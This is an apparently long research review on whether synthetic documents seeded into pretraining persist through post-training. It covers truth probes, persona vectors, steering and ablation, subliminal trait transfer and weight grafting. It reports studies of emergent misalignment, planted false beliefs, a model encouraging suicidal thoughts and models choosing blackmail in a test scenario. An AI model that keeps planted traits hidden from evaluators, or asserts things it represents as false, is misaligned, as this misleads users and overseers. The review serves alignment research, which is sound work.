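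Every model trained on the instructed answers gave the false version when asked, so only the probe could distinguish them. In some, the true version still scored well above the false one, but in most of the models trained on immersive answers, it had fallen below. Two assistants can therefore give the same false answer even though one has kept the pretrained belief and the other has largely lost it.

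Among models trained on instructed answers, those that kept more of the true belief also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding an outlier fact about Pluto, and 0.77 on another. Immersive training produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true.

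That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational and comes from a dozen facts in one model. The instructed answers came from a model that was told to deceive, and the text may have kept some trace of that. The researchers looked for one using content filters and directions for character traits. Neither method predicted which set of answers would cause more misalignment, but both could have missed other traces.

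A larger experiment with wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports shows why a single measure of belief can mislead. As the training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers after training on mathematics rose from 4% to over 60%. The models wrote wrong answers to new questions, but still gave the right answer a higher probability when choosing between a right and a wrong one. The truth probe became worse at telling the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth as the answers became more wrong. An evaluator could report that the true belief was gone, intact or weakened, depending on whether they used written answers, multiple-choice probabilities or the probe.

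Ordinary post-training may resemble the instructed condition more than the immersive one. For example, it teaches an assistant to say that both printer brands are dependable without describing a world where they are. If so, post-training would change answers more than it changes the underlying representation. But the true facts in this study had strong support in pretraining, and a claim planted in a small fraction of the corpus would probably be easier to overwrite.

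### False facts with no post-training afterwards

None of the four studies, including Slocum's, post-trained a model after giving it the false content. Sturgeon's group trained finished assistants to play characters or to misbehave, and Villegas-Suarez's group fine-tuned an existing model on false answers. *Layer of Truth* tested checkpoints from continued pretraining directly.

This leaves open whether deeper beliefs are more likely to survive post-training. A claim that a model uses in many tasks and represents as true could be harder to remove than one it merely repeats. But post-training might leave both kinds of claim intact if its data doesn't cover the subject, or suppress both if it teaches the model to avoid taking sides. Developers use synthetic documents much like Slocum's in midtraining, but studies of midtraining have mostly measured behavior, without checking whether the finished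 model represents the documents' claims as true.

The missing experiment would score the same statements in seeded and control models, before and after identical post-training, with a new probe for each of the four models. The retention ratio could then be calculated from calibrated probe scores instead of answers. Suppose that "Kestrel printers break down less often" scored 0.8 in the seeded base model and 0.5 in the control, then 0.7 and 0.5 after post-training. The ratio would be 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67, against 0.20 for the direct question in the printer example. This would be good evidence that chat answers understated what remained, particularly if purchase orders and answers under challenge also retained more than the direct question did. If the probe ratio were also close to 0.20, post-training would have weakened the belief along with the answer. Graf's models would be a convenient place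 to start, but truth probes may work poorly in models with a billion parameters or fewer. The experimenter would first have to check that the probes can separate ordinary truths from falsehoods.

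## Persona vectors: reading a character from activations

A truth probe tests whether a model treats a claim, such as "Kestrel printers break down less often", as true, so it can't test whether planted text has made the model ruder or more eager to please. For traits like these, researchers use a *persona vector*, a direction in activation space that points from text without the trait toward text with it. They can measure how far a model's activations already lie along that direction, or add the vector to the activations and see whether the model's writing changes. Measuring is the better test of whether a seeded persona is active, but the main study to follow persona vectors through training tested them by adding them to the activations.

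### Extracting a vector

An experimenter who wants a vector for rudeness in a finished assistant goes through five steps:

1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts. One tells the model to be rude and dismissive, the other to be warm and patient.
2. Put the same questions to the model under both prompts and collect the answers.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for rudeness and for coherence, and drop answers that are garbled or don't show the intended manner.
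4. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the remaining answers, and average them separately for the rude and the polite set.
5. Subtract the polite average from the rude one.

In symbols, the vector is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average activation on text that shows the trait and h̄⁻ the average on text that lacks it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions. It doesn't cancel other differences between them, so if the rude answers are also shorter, the vector will partly reflect length. The filter matters because models often ignore an instruction to be rude, and their polite answers would otherwise end up in the rude average.

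Base models need a different procedure because they continue text and haven't been trained to follow a system prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other. They also turned each question into the start of a sentence for the model to finish, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The remaining steps were the same. For each trait, they combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 openings and kept continuations that scored at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

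The extracted vector depends considerably on the form of the text. For the trait they call evil, the researchers also extracted vectors from dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of the three vectors was below 0.5. Yet each vector made the model more malicious in the other formats too, though one of these effects was too small to be statistically clear. There is apparently no single evil direction, so anyone comparing a base model with its finished assistant should avoid extracting one vector from stories and the other from chat answers.

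### Reading and steering

To *read* a trait, an experimenter projects a model's activations h onto the vector:

r = h · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the vector's length. To *steer*, the experimenter changes the activations while the model is writing. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, this is

h′ = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖.

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. Activation lengths change a lot over pretraining, so scaling by μ makes a push of c = 0.5 roughly comparable across checkpoints.

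A real layer has thousands of numbers per token, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the average activations are (5, 2) for rude answers and (2, −2) for polite ones. The vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If a model's activations on some prompt are (4, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. With μ = 4 and c = 0.5, steering adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 times the direction, which moves the activations to (5.2, 2.6) and the reading to 5.2. Taking the reading doesn't change the model's state, but steering moves it to one that the model might never have reached by itself.

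### Four traits followed through the training of Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector already had nearly its full effect by then, while the humor vector had only a weak effect even at the end. The directions may well form earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text.

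The effects were clear but moderate. At the end of pretraining, steering raised the average score for evil from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100 on prompts about Alex, and individual answers varied widely. As controls, the researchers steered with random directions of the same length and with vectors computed from the same data with shuffled labels. Both controls had almost no effect, and the effect of the real vectors was three to ten times as large.

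They then used vectors from the base checkpoints to steer the post-trained versions of the model. Even the early vectors worked on the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. During post-training, SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors dropped at DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. These results measure how much of a trait steering produces, so they don't show how often the trait appears in ordinary answers, where it was rare to begin with.

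Results for a second model family, Apertus, were broadly similar. Steering seemed to affect its finished assistant more than Olmo's, but the researchers also steered it more strongly. For impoliteness, they used a strength of 0.7 on the assistant and 0.15 on the base checkpoints. For sycophancy, they used 0.5 and 0.2. The evil vector did not persist in the same way. Versions from before Apertus had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

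Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions from pretraining and only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. That fits the persona selection model, and their transfer results are good evidence for it.

### Capacity and disposition

The results are much weaker evidence about whether a seeded persona is still active. Steering shows that a model has the *capacity* to produce a trait when pushed, whereas a seeded persona that still affects an assistant would be a *disposition* to show the trait without being pushed. A useful assistant needs the capacity for rudeness anyway, for example to write a villain's dialogue or recognize that a customer's email is hostile. The Olmo vectors also formed from ordinary training text within the first 0.22% of pretraining, so a control model that never saw any planted documents would presumably have them too. Moskvoretskii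 and colleagues did not compare seeded and control models.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had the assistant Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral prompt. He then ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the change in how the speaker was described. From these differences he obtained a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than chance would predict.

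When he added the shared directions to the unmodified assistant at increasing strength, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent, and a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. A version he had fine-tuned on bad advice reached only 27.7%. Because steering could make an assistant with no measurable tendency to misbehave worse than one trained to give harmful advice, successful steering does not prove that a persona was already active.

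Nadaf extracted the directions from a finished assistant, so his experiment also leaves open whether they came from pretraining or post-training.

### What would show that a seeded persona is active

A convincing case needs a higher reading in the seeded assistant than in the control on prompts unrelated to the trait. Suppose both assistants get a question about boiling eggs, and the seeded one has a rudeness reading of 3.2 and the control 2.2. If the gap between their base models was 2.0, the retention ratio is 1.0 / 2.0, or 0.5. Post-training may have changed the size of the activations, so the experimenter should first divide each reading by the average length of that model's activations. It is best to take the reading at the last token of the prompt, or on identical text in both models. Otherwise the reading may be high just because the model has already written something rude, which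 an evaluator could have seen from the output alone.

Because a direction that can be read may still have no influence on behavior, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) also points out, the experimenter should then remove it and see what changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on a language to write in, gives the formula

h′ = h − [(h − m) · d] d,

where d is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average activation at that layer. In the example above, with m = (1, 0), removal changes (4, 1) to (2.44, −1.08). The reading falls from 3.2 to 0.6, which is the reading of the average activation, and everything perpendicular to the direction stays the same. If the seeded assistant then becomes as polite as the control, the direction was contributing to its rudeness. Removing any direction can damage a model a little, so the experimenter should repeat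 the test with a random one.

Two studies of emergent misalignment come close to this design, though the content they tested came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on either insecure or secure code. They then measured the cosine between the shift in each model's activations and a misalignment direction. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the cosine was 0.11 to 0.15 after insecure code and about zero after secure code. The difference therefore came from the content of the training data.

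When Drake and Eberstadt updated all of the model's weights instead, insecure code moved the assistant away from the misalignment direction, by −0.07 on average. Secure code, the control, moved it by almost the same amount, so the shift came from the training method rather than the data.

The removal test used a different model, which had learned from bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction at a band of layers cut the rate to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model had no such effect. An evaluator who doesn't know what was planted might therefore remove a plausible-looking direction, see no change and wrongly conclude that nothing was there.

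Nadaf also removed the shared directions from a misaligned model while it wrote its answers, which reduced misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing random directions made no difference. A substantial part of the behavior remained in both studies. It may depend on other directions, or removal at a few layers may be incomplete. A drop in behavior is good evidence that a direction matters, but the size of the drop probably understates how much of the persona is there.

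Drake and Eberstadt also found that a base model and its assistant can differ in what they represent and what they express. They could read the misalignment direction in the base model, but steering the base model along it mostly produced incoherent text. They therefore had to test the base model's direction by adding it to another model that shared the same pretraining and could express it. This raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, against about 1.1% for random directions. Failing to steer a model toward a trait is thus weak evidence that the model lacks it.

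### Fifty-three traits in two assistants

Persona vectors can also show how accessible many different traits remain after post-training. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits by average score without steering and by the increase under the strongest steering. They labeled a trait *natural* if the model already expressed it, scoring at least 70, and steering added 10 points or less. A trait was *steerable* if it scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and *intractable* if steering added little or they couldn't extract a vector.

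| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner as a therapist | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Manner as an elementary teacher | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Conduct as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out the trait evil because the ordinary method failed on it. The natural traits are mostly ones that developers want, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which therapist traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the natural traits in 16 of 17 cases. Steering most strongly affected traits such as exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up.

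The study doesn't establish that "steerable" traits were learned in pretraining and then suppressed. Zeng and colleagues did not test the base models, so a low score may mean that the model never had much of a tendency toward the trait. The "steerable" label also covers traits that score as high as 60 without steering, which already show in ordinary answers. Natural traits had little room to increase, since a trait at 92 can rise by only 8 points. The study also did not include random vectors for comparison.

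The vectors seem to have contributed little to the classification. The researchers also predicted each trait's label using only the model's ordinary answers and whether it refused to write examples of the trait. These predictions matched the full procedure's labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss.

The exception is evil in gpt-oss-20b, where the vector revealed something that the model's answers would not. The model refused to write any malicious examples, so there were none to average into a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a publicly available version of the same model, fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The average score for evil reached 61.6 out of 100, although individual answers varied enormously. In some of the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning identified that it was heading toward harmful content and then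 changed course. A refusal to produce examples therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the capacity. The experiment did not test whether the original model has any inclination toward malice.

### The Assistant Axis

An experimenter can also measure how far a model is from its usual character, rather than measuring one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three assistants play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hive. They recorded the average activations for each role and for the assistant behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average over all the roles the model fully adopted. It closely matches the main way the roles differ from each other, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

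To learn what the axis represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from assistant models and used it to steer Gemma and Llama base models. The prompts were openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which didn't specify the speaker. Steering toward the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants, more speakers who called themselves friendly or kind, and fewer with a religious purpose. In the base models, that end of the axis evidently represented helpful humans rather than a ready-made AI assistant, and the researchers think post-training added the association with being an AI.

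They also repeated the role analysis with Gemma's base model and found nearly the same main directions as in the assistant. But they ran the base model on answers the assistant had written, so the result shows that both models distinguish these characters in much the same way when reading. It doesn't show that the base model would play them the same way.

The researchers write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Their evidence comes from simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The assistants stayed near their usual position on the axis when discussing coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest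 user message, and requests for practical explanations tended to bring the usual character back.

To test whether the position on the axis influences behavior, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for it. Whenever a reading fell below a threshold τ, they raised it to τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the reading is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

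This gives some support to the idea that default chat evaluations understate persistence. Evaluators mostly ask short, practical questions, which tend to keep a model close to the Assistant. If a seeded character affects answers only when the model has drifted, such questions will miss it. But nobody had seeded the characters that appeared in the study's conversations, and a control model would probably drift too. To connect drift with planted text, an experimenter would have to hold the same long conversations with a seeded and a control assistant, and check whether the seeded one drifts further or toward the planted character. The three assistants in the study also either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether more recent models drift as easily.

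### A preference passed down through ten generations

The clearest case of a trait that shows in activations but not in answers is a fondness for owls. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which it named the owl. This teacher then continued thousands of number sequences, and the researchers kept only outputs made up of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original assistant on those outputs, used that copy's number sequences to train the next copy, and so on for ten generations. Earlier work had found that a preference can pass to a new model through such data even though the data never mentions it.

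At each generation, Vo and colleagues asked the model to choose an animal in 20 different ways and counted how often it mentioned owls. On the same prompts they took a reading:

π = d · [h(model) − h(original)].

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and d is an owl direction of length 1. Each of the three separate chains was scored using a d built only from the teachers of the other two.

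The teachers mentioned an owl in every answer. The rate of owl answers fell to 0.56 in the first generation and 0.21 by the tenth. The reading, as a share of the teacher's, fell to about 0.75 in the first generation and 0.58 by the tenth. Vo and colleagues describe it as close to flat after the first generation. It fell by nearly a quarter between the first and tenth generations, still much less than the rate of owl answers, which fell by more than 60%.

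These curves alone don't prove that a hidden preference remained. An answer either mentions an owl or doesn't, so a small decline in the continuous reading could produce a large decline in mentions. A test with a different system prompt gives much stronger evidence. All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers left the system prompt empty, the three tenth-generation models never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but their readings were still positive on every prompt, at 0.26 to 0.29 of the teacher's. In a control chain that started from a model without the preference, the reading was essentially zero. The trained models therefore differed internally from the control even on questions where their answers showed no trace of the preference. As in the experiments on conditional misalignment, the behavior had become tied to the setting in which the models learned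 it.

A positive reading alone is not enough. Vo and colleagues also built a decoy direction by subtracting the activations on one set of dolphin prompts from those on another. The decoy had nothing to do with owls, yet the tenth-generation models' readings on it were positive and about as large as their readings on a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins. Only steering distinguished the two directions, because the owl–dolphin direction made the original assistant talk about owls and the decoy almost never did. An evaluator without access to the teachers would have had to rely on directions like these.

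The researchers also steered the original assistant with the difference between it and a tenth-generation model. At the strongest setting, 19% of its answers mentioned owls even with an empty system prompt, while the same procedure with the control chain produced none. This shows the direction can cause the behavior. They did not remove the direction from the tenth-generation models, so it is unknown whether those models' owl answers under the default prompt depended on it.

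The measured decline doesn't carry over to post-training, because no model in these chains acquired the preference and then went through further training. Each generation started as a fresh copy of the original assistant, so the decline reflects how much of the preference each copy picked up from its predecessor's number sequences. Post-training keeps changing the weights of one model, with varied data that may directly oppose what the model learned before. The owl preference also came from light fine-tuning of a finished assistant, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences. A persona from pretraining could fade much faster under post-training, or hardly at all.

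## Further training and weight transplants as tests of what remains

Further training can test whether seeded content persists after post-training. If post-training only hid the content, for example by teaching the assistant to answer neutrally, then training on something unrelated might weaken that habit and make the content reappear. If a trace remains in the weights, a seeded assistant should also relearn the content from fewer examples than a control assistant needs.

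If unrelated training brings the content back in the seeded model but not in the control, that is good evidence that the content had persisted. The content may still be present even if it doesn't return, because the training may have left intact the post-trained habit that hides it. A relearning test is more sensitive because its examples train the model directly toward the content.

### A relearning test for the printer claim

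To run the test on the Kestrel claim, an experimenter would:

1. Choose a question on which the seeded and control assistants both favor Kestrel in 50% of trials, so that neither has a head start.
2. Fine-tune both on the same new examples favoring Kestrel, in the same order and with the same settings.
3. Test both after every ten examples and note when each first favors Kestrel in 75% of trials.
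4. Repeat the procedure with a claim that appeared in neither model's documents, such as that Alder scanners are more reliable than Finch scanners.
5. Repeat everything with the examples in several different orders.

The invented results below show the average number of examples needed.

| Claim taught | Seeded | Control | Control ÷ seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel printers are more reliable | 40 | 160 | 4.0 |
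| Alder scanners are more reliable | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |

The seeded model learned the Kestrel claim four times as fast as the control. It also learned the scanner claim 1.25 times as fast, perhaps because training on so many product reviews made it quicker to pick up any brand preference. Dividing 4.0 by 1.25 leaves a 3.2-fold speedup specific to printers.

### Benign fine-tuning after post-training

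Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different text about AI, then tested whether further training would undo the effects of post-training. They fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data: multiple-choice questions from midtraining, rewritten as chats, and Python tasks. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them, whatever the pretraining text. If post-training had only masked what the models learned earlier, the rates should have moved back toward those of the base models.

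The test was weaker than the amount of training suggests. With the matched system prompt, post-training had moved the rates of three of the four main models by less than four points, so those models had almost no change to reverse. Only the model with misalignment documents had room for a large reversion, from about 27% back to 51%. The further training also resembled the post-training it was supposed to disturb. The models had already seen the multiple-choice data in chat format during SFT, and the Python tasks came from the same family of post-training data.

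An earlier version of the experiment by the same team gave the opposite result. After about 120 million tokens of similar data, the unfiltered model and the one with misalignment documents returned to their base models' misalignment rates, while the filtered model and the one with alignment documents became slightly better aligned. The team took this as evidence that models revert to what they learned before post-training. But the earlier models received their synthetic documents only in midtraining, and the alignment documents were added to a filtered corpus. The later experiment used new models, many more documents and six times as much further training, so it is unclear which change made the reversion disappear. The later result deserves more weight because too little further training can't explain the lack of reversion.

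Tice's team also fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection. Because the team compared the models only after this training, it could have missed a difference in how quickly they became misaligned.

### Elasticity theory

The idea that models spring back toward pretraining comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call it *elasticity* and derive it from data compression. A model that gives a piece of text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so training that makes text more probable also shortens its code. Ji's team treats a model trained on pretraining data D₁ and alignment data D₂ as one code for both, which assigns each response x the probability

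p(x) = (|D₁| · p₁(x) + |D₂| · p₂(x)) / (|D₁| + |D₂|).

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the response in the two datasets. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the other dataset, it has 99.9% of the weight, because saving a bit on common text shortens the total code more than saving a bit on rare text.

The researchers then add a small third dataset to represent later fine-tuning. By their theorem, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring more. Alignment is the softer spring, so a little further training should disturb it a lot while hardly affecting what the model learned in pretraining.

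They tested two predictions. To test *resistance*, they split a fine-tuning dataset into thirds and saved the model after each third. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, though some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.0002. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote simpler answers.

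The *rebound* experiments fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive examples lost their positive tone faster, and the decline then leveled off. Larger models and models with more pretraining also declined faster at first. But the models with the most positive training ended up more negative than the others, which a pull back toward a shared pretrained state does not obviously explain.

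### Testing the theory's assumptions

The formula assumes that a model learns from all its data at once, but in practice the order of training matters a great deal. If pretraining had 99.9% of the weight, post-training would hardly change a model's answers, yet it turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the dispatch task, a few late examples overturned a motive that the model had learned from far more text.

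The theorem also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent, but in the rebound experiments the last dataset was the direct opposite of the one before it. Training on negative reviews would make a model more negative even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. Training on unrelated text is a fairer test of elasticity, and Tice's later experiment did this and found no sign of elasticity.

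A third assumption is that responses in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, so datasets differ only in size. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that variety matters too. They taught models to refuse harmful requests with data ranging from one fixed sentence to refusals in ten styles. Among models that were equally safe after this training, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

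The direction of the theorem is also doubtful. Ji's team measures fit with a normalized rate, log M − γ, where γ is the compressed length divided by the original length and M is the number of possible responses, so a higher value means better compression. According to the theorem, this value rises for both datasets as later fine-tuning data is added, but the researchers interpret the rise as a loss of fit. Under their own assumptions, adding a little unrelated data would slightly improve the fit to the alignment data, because it evens out a mixture that pretraining dominates. The theorem may still be right that the smaller dataset's fit changes faster, but the evidence for reversion has to come from experiments.

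Some later experiments support it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways. One set contained the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the model's weights most, and another contained examples with gradients near the median. The large-gradient examples left the assistants closer to their base models than the median examples did, with a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.51 against 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also damaged safety more. Qwen complied with 18.4% of harmful prompts after training on them, compared with 5.8% after the median examples and 2.1% before any fine-tuning.

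But the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual long replies. Learning to answer briefly could by itself make an assistant write more like a base model. Bach and colleagues also checked whether training on these examples moves the weights back toward the base model, and found only a modest tendency, confined to the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. Their result may also help explain why Tice's models did not revert, since data that resembles a model's earlier training should produce small gradients.

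Huang and colleagues found that models return to baseline from either direction. Models they had fine-tuned on harmful advice lost most of their misalignment after a few steps on good advice, and models trained to be safe quickly became unsafe again. Fast reversal is therefore a general property of recent fine-tuning, not one specific to alignment.

### Histories that leave a trace when behavior matches

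The same study contains the closest existing version of the relearning test. Huang's team fine-tuned base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for 128 to 1,024 steps toward a behavior, such as producing safe answers or positive reviews. They then trained each model on opposite data until its score matched its starting score, to within half a percentage point in most settings. When they taught the original behavior again, models that had been trained longer the first time relearned it faster in every setting they tried.

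The researchers also found the trace without retraining, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the first-stage data at the matched point. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.38 in a model that had never trained on them, −1.15 after 128 steps of first training, and −1.04 after 1,024, even though all the models behaved about equally safely. A typical token was about 40% more probable after 1,024 steps than in the model that had never trained on the safe answers. A pull toward pretraining can't explain why the difference grows with the length of the first training.

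Two models with the same safety score can differ in this way because the score only counts how often answers are safe. Both can be safe 60% of the time but favor different safe answers. If one already gives more probability to the kind of safe answer in the training data, it will learn faster from that data. All the traces came from fine-tuning, with no full post-training in between, so the study doesn't measure how long a trace from pretraining would last.

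*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related result for pretraining. Models that had seen aligned and misaligned text on different schedules during pretraining received the same fine-tuning on aligned examples. Afterwards, almost none of their freely written text was misaligned. But prompts that directly probed next-token probabilities showed that misaligned completions were still more likely after one schedule than after the other.

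*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026) tests the principle under tighter control, using much smaller networks. Mutlu trained pairs of image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

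In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu scored how much their internal representations differed, with 0 meaning a perfect match, and these pairs averaged 0.139. In a longer run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates of shared training, so the difference was not fading.

This shows that equally accurate networks can differ internally, but not that either network retained something the other had lost. Given 500 examples of each digit, a simple classifier trained on each network's activations could identify the digits about equally well. Mutlu also did not compare pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in different sequences, so part of the 0.139 may be ordinary variation between training runs. In the printer example, the experimenter would therefore have to show that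 any difference between the activations of the seeded and control assistants concerns Kestrel.

### Moving a seeded change into a finished assistant

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, published in October, transplant seeded content instead of retraining it. They train a base model on synthetic documents, record how its weights change, and add that change to the finished assistant:

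θ_graft = θ_post + α · Δ, where Δ = θ_base+documents − θ_base.

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and α is normally 1. They call this *grafting*. The graft contains the changes due to both the documents and post-training, but neither kind of training acted on the result of the other. Comparing the graft with a model that went through both in sequence therefore gives an idea of what post-training does to seeded content.

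The researchers made this comparison with Qwen3 14B and one of the AuditBench behaviors, withholding information from users who might harm animals. They gave one model the documents in midtraining and then 200,000 post-training examples. A control model received ordinary text instead of the documents. They also trained one copy of the control directly on the documents after post-training and added the grafted change to another copy.

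| Model | Belief that entities invented in the documents are real | Behavior score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 53% | 29 |
| Documents, then post-training | 94–95% | 46 |
| Documents after post-training | 94–95% | 66 |
| Graft | 94–95% | 72 |

After post-training, the model's belief that the documents' invented companies and people existed was still as strong as the graft's, but its behavior score was only 17 points above the control's, while the graft's was 43 points above. An evaluator who looked only at behavior would have underestimated how much of the documents' content remained. The belief test is easy to pass, though, because it only requires classifying an entity as real or fictional, and nothing in the post-training data would have contradicted the answer.

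A larger test used versions of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super that another group had midtrained on documents about an AI constitution. The table shows how often each model chose blackmail in a scenario like Anthropic's. The pre-SFT figures come from the group that midtrained the models.

| Stage | Control | Midtrained on the constitution | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
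| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The benefit of the documents was 19 points before SFT, 5.5 after SFT, and 12.5 after RL. With 400 samples per model, chance could explain the 5.5-point benefit but is unlikely to explain the 12.5-point one. The retention ratios are 0.29 after SFT and 0.66 after RL, although the scores from before SFT may not be fully comparable. This is some of the best evidence that seeded content can survive reinforcement learning in a large model, and also that post-training can remove much of its effect.

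The graft almost eliminated blackmail in the same assistants, so the finished models could still use what the documents taught. The midtrained model must have lost much of the effect because post-training altered or counteracted it. But the graft did not test persistence, because Nutter and colleagues added it after post-training and did not train the grafted model further.

Grafting also shows only roughly where a belief is stored. A change learned in the base model still works when experimenters add it to post-trained weights, so the belief can't depend much on the exact weights around it. In Olmo 3 32B, a single change learned before post-training worked at every later stage, including after RL. Nutter's team infers from the graft's success that such knowledge is "largely orthogonal" to what post-training changes. Measuring the angle between the grafted change and the post-training change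 would not settle this, since almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The method also does not identify which layers hold the belief, because it moves the whole change at once.

One experiment shows that a change can be present in an assistant's weights without showing in its answers. The researchers trained a Qwen base model on bad medical advice in chat format, then added the resulting weight change to the assistant. At its original strength, the change made 0.13% of the assistant's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 15.0% for an assistant trained directly on the same advice. When they tripled the change, the rate rose to 15.8% and most answers were still coherent. An evaluator could test for planted documents in the same way, by amplifying the seeded model's difference from a control and checking whether the planted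 claim appears. The evaluator would have to amplify the control too, since tripling almost any weight change will alter a model's answers.

### Whether fast relearning needs a stored trace

Fast relearning could reflect a general readiness to learn. Any pretrained model has already learned what printers and reviews are, so it needs few examples to pick up a brand preference. Comparing the seeded assistant with a control removes most of this problem, and the scanner claim in the invented test removes some of the rest.

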